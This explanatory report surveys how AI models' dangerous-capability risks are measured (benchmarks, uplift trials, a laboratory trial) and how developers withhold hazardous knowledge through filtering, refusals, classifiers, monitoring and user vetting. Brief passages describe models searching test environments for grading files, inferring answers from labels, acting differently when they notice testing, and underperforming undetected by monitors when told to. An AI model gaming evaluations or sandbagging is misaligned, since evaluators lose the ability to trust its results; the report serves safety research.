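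OpenAI released Sol and Astra ten weeks apart, and Astra improved on Sol far more in cybersecurity than in biology. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 68.7% of problems and Astra 99.2%, with four attempts at each. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test of breaking through software barriers, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. None of the biology results showed a gain close to these. A single forecast of "dangerous capability" for the next generation would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of the two fields.

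### Nuclear and radiological knowledge

There is very little public evidence about models' nuclear or radiological knowledge. AISI's trends report gives scores for chemistry, biology and computer security, but none for these subjects. OpenAI's assessment of Astra has a single category for biological and chemical risks and no nuclear category, and Reflection AI's four categories don't include one either.

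One likely reason is that much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A company needs people with security clearance to write an answer key, and those people can't publish it. Governments may have unreleased results, so the lack of published ones isn't evidence that models know little. A larger model should recall more of the open literature on nuclear physics and engineering, as in other subjects.

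Chemistry gets less attention than biology, although the two share a risk category. OpenAI focuses on biological tests because it considers biological threats more severe, and it also uses the results as indicators of chemical risk. This makes AISI's chemistry results unusually useful, although they include no models later than October 2025.

### Why the scores can mislead

Refusals distort comparisons between generations more than anything else. OpenAI has a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The most common expert answers to its questions are right 80% of the time. Astra's published percentages imply that it answered 38 questions correctly, refused or sidestepped 16 and got 6 wrong. Its score then depends on what the tester does with the 16:

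| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 out of 60 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 38 out of 44 | 86% |
| Count them as correct | 54 out of 60 | 90% |

Astra scores well below the experts by the first method and above them by the other two. OpenAI reports the first and third, and SecureBio generally leaves refusals out. Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit, but it makes a model that refuses more appear to know more. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training that made it refuse more. Leaving refusals out means that models are scored on different sets of questions. Claude Opus 4 had one of the best scores on the human pathogens test by that method, even though it refused over 90% of the questions.

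Many tests have also become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models mostly scored below human experts on the public multiple-choice tests in early 2023 and have since come close to perfect scores on most of them. The Virology Capabilities Test was the exception. Epoch AI's chart of these scores draws partly on results that Dev and colleagues at RAND published in 2025. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical biology because they, too, have become too easy. Once scores are near the maximum, the next generation can improve a great deal without the score moving. Multiple-choice tests reach this point sooner partly because they show the model the right answer among the wrong ones, a hint that no real user could give.

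Leaked material can inflate scores too. OpenAI thinks this may have happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. The memory would be just as useful to an attacker whose target still had the old flaw, but it is little evidence of how well Astra would exploit a new one. The programs in SRE-Bench were written privately to avoid this problem, so Astra's 99.2% there is more convincing.

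Models sometimes find clues in the test's own software. In a test on protein binding, OpenAI didn't tell models how many of five candidates were right, but some early versions of a model worked out from a label in the test environment that only one was. During a biology task, Reflection AI's Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, searched their environment for files about grading but found nothing that helped. Formatting problems can instead make scores too low. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and Reflection AI had to remove it so that the scoring program wouldn't treat correct answers as missing.

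A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. AISI searched over 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without its monitors reliably catching it, but only when researchers told it to.

Scores can also be too low because testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model and raised its score on a set of security tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A determined user with months to work might raise it further. Some of the apparent gain from one generation to the next may come from testers getting better at their work.

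Secrecy keeps test questions out of training text and hazardous material out of circulation. AISI keeps its questions secret, and *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's newer tests as non-public too. But outsiders then can't check the answer keys for mistakes or judge whether the questions are relevant. AISI also doesn't name the models it tests, so readers can see that the best score rose in a given year but can't tell which release raised it, or whether that model was larger, was better trained or refused less often.

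## Whether people with a model can do more than people with the internet

A benchmark gives a model a question worded by an expert. A real user has to think of the question, judge the answer and act on it, and can fail at any step. Uplift trials include the user by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. On written tasks, people with recent models do clearly better. In the only large laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, people with models did not do clearly better. Researchers disagree about whether this was mainly because the participants lacked manual skill or because the models gave poor advice.

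### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to an internet-only group or a group with a model, and give both groups the same task. They assign people at random because those who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, for example by being better with computers. Graders then mark the work without knowing which group it came from.

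Suppose each group has 100 people, and 5 succeed with the internet alone while 17 succeed with a model. Researchers can report this result in three ways:

- The difference is 12 percentage points.
- The risk ratio compares the chances of success. It is 17% divided by 5%, or 3.4.
- The odds ratio compares the odds, which are successes divided by failures. It is 17/83 divided by 5/95, or 3.9.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close when success is rare and differ more when it is common. If 50% of one group and 80% of the other succeed, the second group is 1.6 times as likely to succeed, which is the risk ratio, but the odds ratio is 4. People often read an odds ratio of 4 as "four times as likely", which would be badly wrong here.

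A trial also reports a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, chance could explain the difference, and the result isn't statistically significant. The model may still have had an effect, because with few participants or few successes, the interval can be wide enough to include both no effect and a large one.

What a trial measures also depends on which version of the model participants use. The ordinary product's refusals limit what they can do, so the trial measures available capability. If the developer has switched off the safeguards, the trial measures something closer to unrestricted capability. Most trials end with a written plan or a set of answers, because this is cheap and nobody handles anything dangerous, but graders then have to guess whether the plan would work. In laboratory trials, researchers can observe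 whether the work succeeds, but these trials take months and, for safety, use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

### The trials of 2024

In one of the earliest trials, RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The trial had only 15 teams, and its models dated from the summer of 2023. Participants also complained that the models refused requests, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

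OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and half students. The company gave them a research version that refused less. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Chan and colleagues describe this as at most a mild uplift, and the increases weren't statistically significant.

These two results did a lot to shape the view that chatbots add little to a search engine. They were reasonable evidence about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, though both trials could have missed a moderate effect. They provide very little evidence about models released two or three years later.

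### Written tasks with newer models

By 2025, results on written tasks had changed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task, either with models or without. Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

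Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang's team describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and the review by Chan and colleagues repeats the phrase, but accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The effect is large on either measure and far too big to attribute to chance, though the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

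On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with 22% for virologists. On the human pathogens test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, compared with 31% for experts. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long design problem where the internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for it. They suspect this removed the need to find the right source, which is where models help most. If they are right, a model adds less for someone who already has the relevant paper. But the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so the result is shaky.

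The study's main weakness is that all its written-test results come from ten people. Participants also knew which condition they were in, as they do in every trial of this kind, and may have tried harder with the tool they expected to work.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has tested experts as well as novices. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, biologists with the model scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those without it scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders didn't consider even the best plans fully viable.

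A score of 0.64 is 1.73 times 0.37, so the newer model has the smaller ratio, but this doesn't show that it helped less, because the tasks were different and the ratio has a ceiling. When the comparison group scores 0.37, even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 2.7. Ratios for experts will tend to look small for this reason, even when the model brings them close to a complete answer.

A model's help to trained biologists may affect the danger more than its help to novices. Biologists already have the manual skills, so they are more likely to turn a better plan into a result. There are far fewer of them, though, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial measuring how much a model helps them.

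### Novices' protocols and the other three fields

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Without the underlying rates, we can't tell whether this was a rise from, say, 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

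AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. This is evidence of uplift only if they succeed more often than people with the internet, which the claim does not establish.

Trials outside biology are rare. The largest is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited 527 people and assigned each to the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear field. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't completed a degree in the subject. Participants planned an imaginary attack on paper, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved a model.

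In each field, the researchers divided participants into three groups. One had only the internet, one used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and one planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and improve an existing one. They counted an uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new and revised plans on the same measure, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale.

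| Field | Share of model instruction that experts rated as expert level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Experts judged the model's chemical and radiological instruction equally good, but only the radiological plans clearly improved. Expert-level instruction gives no uplift if people can find something just as useful on the web, or if they can't use what the model tells them.

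The model may still have helped where the table has a "No". The rule requires two significant results on the same measure, with roughly 35 to 50 people in each group and a statistical correction that makes significance harder to reach, so it would miss many moderate effects. In chemistry, for example, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are the experts' opinions about what would have happened. After the trial, Amazon trained the model further and changed its filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

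### Why users can do worse than the model alone

On many of the written tests, novices could have raised their scores most by copying the model's answer. On the molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 25%; models alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 42% and 61%.

Some of the loss came from novices overruling correct answers. Participants who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, and 83% of those with models made some attempt to check the output. Checking is sensible in general, but it lowers the scores of people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group.

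Novices with models scored higher than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. For the best model, the scores were 28% and 21%. The advantage may not be real, because a few participants found the questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early for this reason.

A University of Oxford trial of medical advice shows a much larger gap. Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to read short descriptions of a medical problem and say what the condition might be and where to seek help. Given the same descriptions on their own, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a comparison group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often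 left out important details and didn't always use the model's correct suggestions.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from how participants received the problem. Zhang's novices had a complete exam question to paste into the model, while the Oxford participants had to decide what to type. Someone attempting a long project is closer to the second situation, because they have to work out what to ask when something goes wrong. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but the results on practical advice in *HelpBench* suggest that this has improved slowly.

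### The laboratory trial

Laboratory trials were tiny until 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its own employees, who had never done laboratory work. Those with a model did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Then Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial. One of the people behind that trial explained for METR (2026) that models had begun to outscore experts on written biology tests, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

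*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory methods. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each worked alone on five tasks that together were a harmless model of producing a virus. The organisers told them the goal of each task and taught them safety, but gave them no instructions and no help with the equipment. Participants also had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

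Of these people, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but firewalls blocked chatbots and AI summaries. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so that the groups started equal. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

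The trial's main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five with the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded in total, and the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

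The rest of the data suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. That result had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, the completion rate was higher among people with models.

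Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to a language model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true effect is positive is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which calls for some caution because researchers who do so may pick a method that gives a flattering result. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

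Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend without a significant advantage, which seems to me an accurate summary of the numbers.

The trial had so few successes because the work was harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 19% with the internet and 40% with models, and outside forecasters had also guessed too high. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

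Conditions in the laboratory were easier than those an attacker would face in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers had simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. But participants had only eight weeks, while an attacker could take a year, and they weren't allowed to study at home.

The way people used the models may also have held them back. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, which models had recently become good at reading. In the cell culture task, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

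### Where the attempts went wrong

Critics and supporters of the tacit knowledge explanation both cited the null result as evidence for their side. Better models wouldn't help novices much if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but could help a great deal if they failed because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tried to separate these explanations by going through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had models.

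They focused on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set, pick a suitable method and assemble the components. A model should help most with the two choices, because they need no manual skill.

| Stage | People who got this far | People lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
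| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which gave a success rate of 21% and made it look as if most people had a good plan and then failed in the lab. But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right, and their notebooks show that they then used the wrong ones.

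If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and had succeeded at the same rate (12 of 29), about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The success rate among all 77 would have risen from 16% to 32%.

That estimate of 25 is probably too high. The 29 people who arrived at a workable plan weren't a random sample. They were probably more careful, quicker to learn or better at questioning the model, which would also have helped them at the bench. The other 31 might have succeeded less often even with a perfect plan. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this by saying that the rate "could be as high as 41%". But 25 could also be too low. A better model might have got some of the other 17 people started or helped with the manual work, and people with a good plan from the beginning would have had more time to practise.

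The estimate also covers only one task, and completing the core sequence required three. That task was the only one in which the internet-only group had the higher success rate, which is consistent with bad advice cancelling out whatever help the models gave. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so manual skill, or something else the plan didn't cover, remained a serious obstacle.

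Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This is a good argument that the null result is out of date for planning, but no trial has yet measured whether the better advice helps novices in a laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

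The argument about one trial stems from an older one about whether inexperience protects the public. Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and found the research on AI and biological risk immature and often speculative. They concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. The trials by RAND and OpenAI supported that conclusion, as does the long-standing view among scholars of weapons programmes that such work depends on unwritten skill passed on in person.

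Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for an attack, and argue that people can describe in words what makes such projects succeed. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

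Their evidence shows that models could state the necessary guidance when experts asked the questions. It doesn't show that a novice could get the same guidance or carry it out. Participants in the laboratory trial had newer models than these, and many ended up with unworkable plans. One successful attacker is also weak evidence of how often people succeed, because failed attempts attract much less attention.

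Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more careful case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They think the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

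Jia and her colleagues accept that expert judgement of this last kind is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which many people acquire. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer living things.

The results of the laboratory trial partly support them. More than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture without a teacher, although the organisers had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But so many participants failed at the most basic manual skill, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, that the organisers had to relax the entry requirement for the later tasks on the second day. Students with degrees or in iGEM teams have had teachers and working laboratories,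 so their numbers show that people can learn the skills, but not that someone working alone and in secret would learn them as easily.

Jia and colleagues also rely on training material being plentiful and free. But if novices can learn the manual skills from videos, the internet-only group can learn them too, as it largely did with cell culture. The argument therefore raises the estimate of how dangerous novices already are, without raising the estimate of what a model adds. To support a conclusion about uplift, it needs the further premise that once manual skill is no longer the main obstacle, the remaining obstacles are choosing a plan and working out why it failed, which models are getting better at. The transcripts from the trial are the best evidence for that premise so far, but they come from one task.

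How much protection inexperience gives therefore depends heavily on the project. If a task needs only routine steps that fail in common ways, a good adviser could make up for most of a beginner's inexperience. But a step that fails in undocumented ways would still stop most beginners, whatever model they had. Nobody in this dispute has shown publicly which kind of task the most dangerous projects involve, and there are good reasons not to publish such an analysis.

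### What a trial with current models would need

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. Reflection AI ran an uplift trial on its open-weight model Beam, but the 20 participants only wrote plans, and the comparison group used another model instead of the internet alone. A September 2026 review of the field by Chan and colleagues still relied on the trial with mid-2025 models for its evidence on novices in the laboratory.

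Repeating that trial at the same size would probably give another unclear answer. A standard formula gives the number of people needed:

n = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of people in each group.
- p₁ is the expected success rate with the internet alone, and p₂ is the expected rate with a model.
- 8.56 is the constant for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

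For the success rates that Hong's team expected, 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 or so they planned for. If the internet-only group again succeeds 6.6% of the time, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take nearly 350 people per group, or about 700 people in a laboratory for eight weeks. If models have improved enough to raise the rate to 30% in the group that uses them, about 45 people per group would be enough. A trial of the original size could therefore detect a very large improvement but not a moderate one.

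Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured how far each one gets instead of only who finishes. The 2025 trial found its most consistent differences in how far people got. Researchers could also give participants more training with the models, or more time. It is harder to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the 2025 trial was under way, so participants had it for only the last two weeks. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

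## What safeguards on closed models withhold

The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Ordinary users of a closed model have those filters on. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was the most capable model the company had ever offered to the public. But Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the previous generation, answered most of the questions that users asked Fable 5 about biology and chemistry.

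A developer can withhold knowledge by selecting the training text, training the model to refuse, filtering questions or answers, having staff review account activity, and deciding who may use the full model. All of these make it harder for people with good reasons to ask, and some should remain more effective than others as models improve.

### Leaving hazardous texts out of the training data

A model can't recall a fact that never appeared in its training text, so the most thorough safeguard is to remove text containing dangerous information before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full text and others on filtered versions.

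The filter could work in two steps. A program searched for technical terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of documents contained too few of them to be flagged. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

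The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about harmless knowledge close to weapons work. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. They also resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, which matters most for models that anyone can download.

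Search tools undo much of the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could have found the abstract too, so the model would add little. That is a fair reply for a fact found in one paper, but it is weaker when the answer is scattered over many papers, because combining them is one of the things models do best. However, a filtered model might not know what to search for, and the experiment couldn't test this because the models were given the right abstract.

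Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model also withholds it from legitimate researchers. A developer can't restore it just for a vaccine laboratory, and a filter as broad as the strictest one also removes a lot of ordinary biology. For closed models, O'Brien's team suggests keeping the sensitive literature in a separate database that the model can consult only when a trusted user is asking. This would rely on the filtered model's ability to use information it looks up, which is a weakness when the model has search tools.

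Filtering will probably have to become more thorough as models grow, because larger models learn facts from fewer documents. If hazardous facts follow the pattern that Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references, a filter that misses one relevant document in ten would lose its effect after a fairly modest increase in model size. Better reasoning also lets a model work out some of what it never read. This is extrapolation, since the filtered models were small, handled only text and hadn't been trained as assistants. Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filter their training data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

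### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model but changes how the model responds to requests for it. It costs much less than retraining on different text, and a developer can adjust it after each complaint. But it doesn't cleanly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

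*BioTIER* is SecureBio's attempt to draw the boundary more carefully. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them by who should get an answer:

| Subject of the prompt | Number of prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | No general user |
| Biomedical research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
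| Harmless biology, including questions that only sound dangerous | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biology belongs in the top row. If they are right, a model that refuses to discuss viruses at all withholds a great deal of useful science for very little gain in safety. The middle row is harder to handle, because refusal training alone doesn't enable a model to distinguish a verified scientist from someone who claims to be one.

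The latest evidence from Anthropic doesn't show models getting steadily better at refusing harmful requests, even though better models understand more of the context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Safety instructions added in the ordinary chat product improved the results. Developers have to train and test this behaviour again in every generation.

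### Filters on questions and answers

Because a model's own refusals are unreliable, developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the conversation for signs of misuse. When a classifier in Fable 5 detects a request about computer security, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic widened the filter because it was no longer certain the narrower one was enough, particularly against well-resourced groups doing risky research.

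The company admits that the filter catches harmless requests, but says the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is an average across all users, so a virologist may encounter the filter in nearly every session even if a novelist never does. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Its computer security filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

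Sending a question to an older model serves researchers better than refusing it, but it also means that the help available to ordinary users can grow over time. Opus 4.8, which now answers these questions, is already a strong model. If Anthropic later replaces it in that role with a newer one, ordinary users will get better answers on biology too, though still a generation behind the best.

Filters don't have to weaken as models improve, since developers can improve the filters too. AISI found that the best safeguards now take experts far longer to overcome, but that protection varies between models and every system it tested had weaknesses. An outside bug bounty for Fable 5's security filters produced no general way past them in over 1,000 hours, though Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to rule one out. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining method slow and expensive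 enough that the company can detect people using it, which depends on monitoring accounts over time.

### Monitoring accounts

Filters mostly check one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern spread across thousands of messages that each look ordinary. Reviewing an account's history can reveal such a pattern, so Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic says it won't train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes nearly all of it afterwards. A laboratory with unpublished results or patients' records may still be unwilling to accept those terms.

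Monitoring usually works after the model has answered, so it withholds nothing at first. The developer can then ban the account, tighten the filters or inform the authorities. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five worrying cases of biological research that monitoring had found on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published evidence of this kind.

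| Case | What the user wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible | The filter blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit documents from the same research |
| 2 | Planning and data analysis for research on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to two older, weaker ones |
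| 3 | A grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of animal venom molecules and software to optimise them, with the stated goal of new medicines | The filter let most of the work through |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins on a computer for a national research programme | The filter let most of the work through |

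The filter let the last two cases through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and these cases involved scientists working on new molecules that could become either drugs or poisons. In the third case, the stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the filter didn't cover that request either.

Anthropic concludes from the first two cases that its filters work well on the subjects they are meant to cover. That seems right for the second case, where the company estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. The first is less reassuring. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator of the service through which the scientists reached Claude was back within days. The operator also began using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and one developer's refusals withhold little if a competitor's model gives the same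 help. Anthropic hasn't said which model the operator used or whether it answered those requests.

The cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the physician Céline Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that all the pathogens were current threats to public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and that armed forces fund such work to protect their own troops. All five users hid that they were using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Koblentz said that such secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but could equally come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers.

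The cases also don't show how common such work is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and only from those it had detected. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much Claude improved the grant applications. Because all five users were scientists, the cases provide no evidence about novices.

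They do show fairly clearly that some professional biologists want the leading models enough to get around a ban, and that a filter can't sort their work by purpose. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to check who the user is.

### Full abilities for vetted users

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has the stricter filters. Mythos 5.1 is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and it relaxes the filters only in the user's field. Biologists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned a similar program for computer security. Scores for "the model" are therefore a better guide to Mythos 5.1 than to Fable 5.1, the version available to the public.

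OpenAI similarly gives selected defenders more access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities than the public. Such restrictions are awkward because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Anthropic sets its limits differently, letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

An exercise in the Anthropic system card suggests what researchers outside such programmes lose. Five teams, each with a biologist and specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. They generally used an early version of the model without its safeguards. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. This was only their opinion, and no team tried working without it. But the task was purely defensive, and a broad filter may block work of this kind.

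Vetting also favours people who are easy to vet. The first biology programme was to admit only a small number of researchers, and a scientist at a little-known university, or in a country the developer doesn't serve, may be unable to get access.

Vetting users should hold up better than filters as models improve, because it doesn't depend on guessing someone's purpose from a technical question. But checking a person's employer doesn't reveal their purpose either. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have passed an identity check honestly. Vetting probably works best against people with no scientific standing, who are also the least able to use the model's answers.

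US law required none of these layers when Anthropic published its cases. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for its efforts but called it a serious problem that they were voluntary. Inglesby said no US policy required developers to assess their models for biological risks.

### Checks on DNA orders

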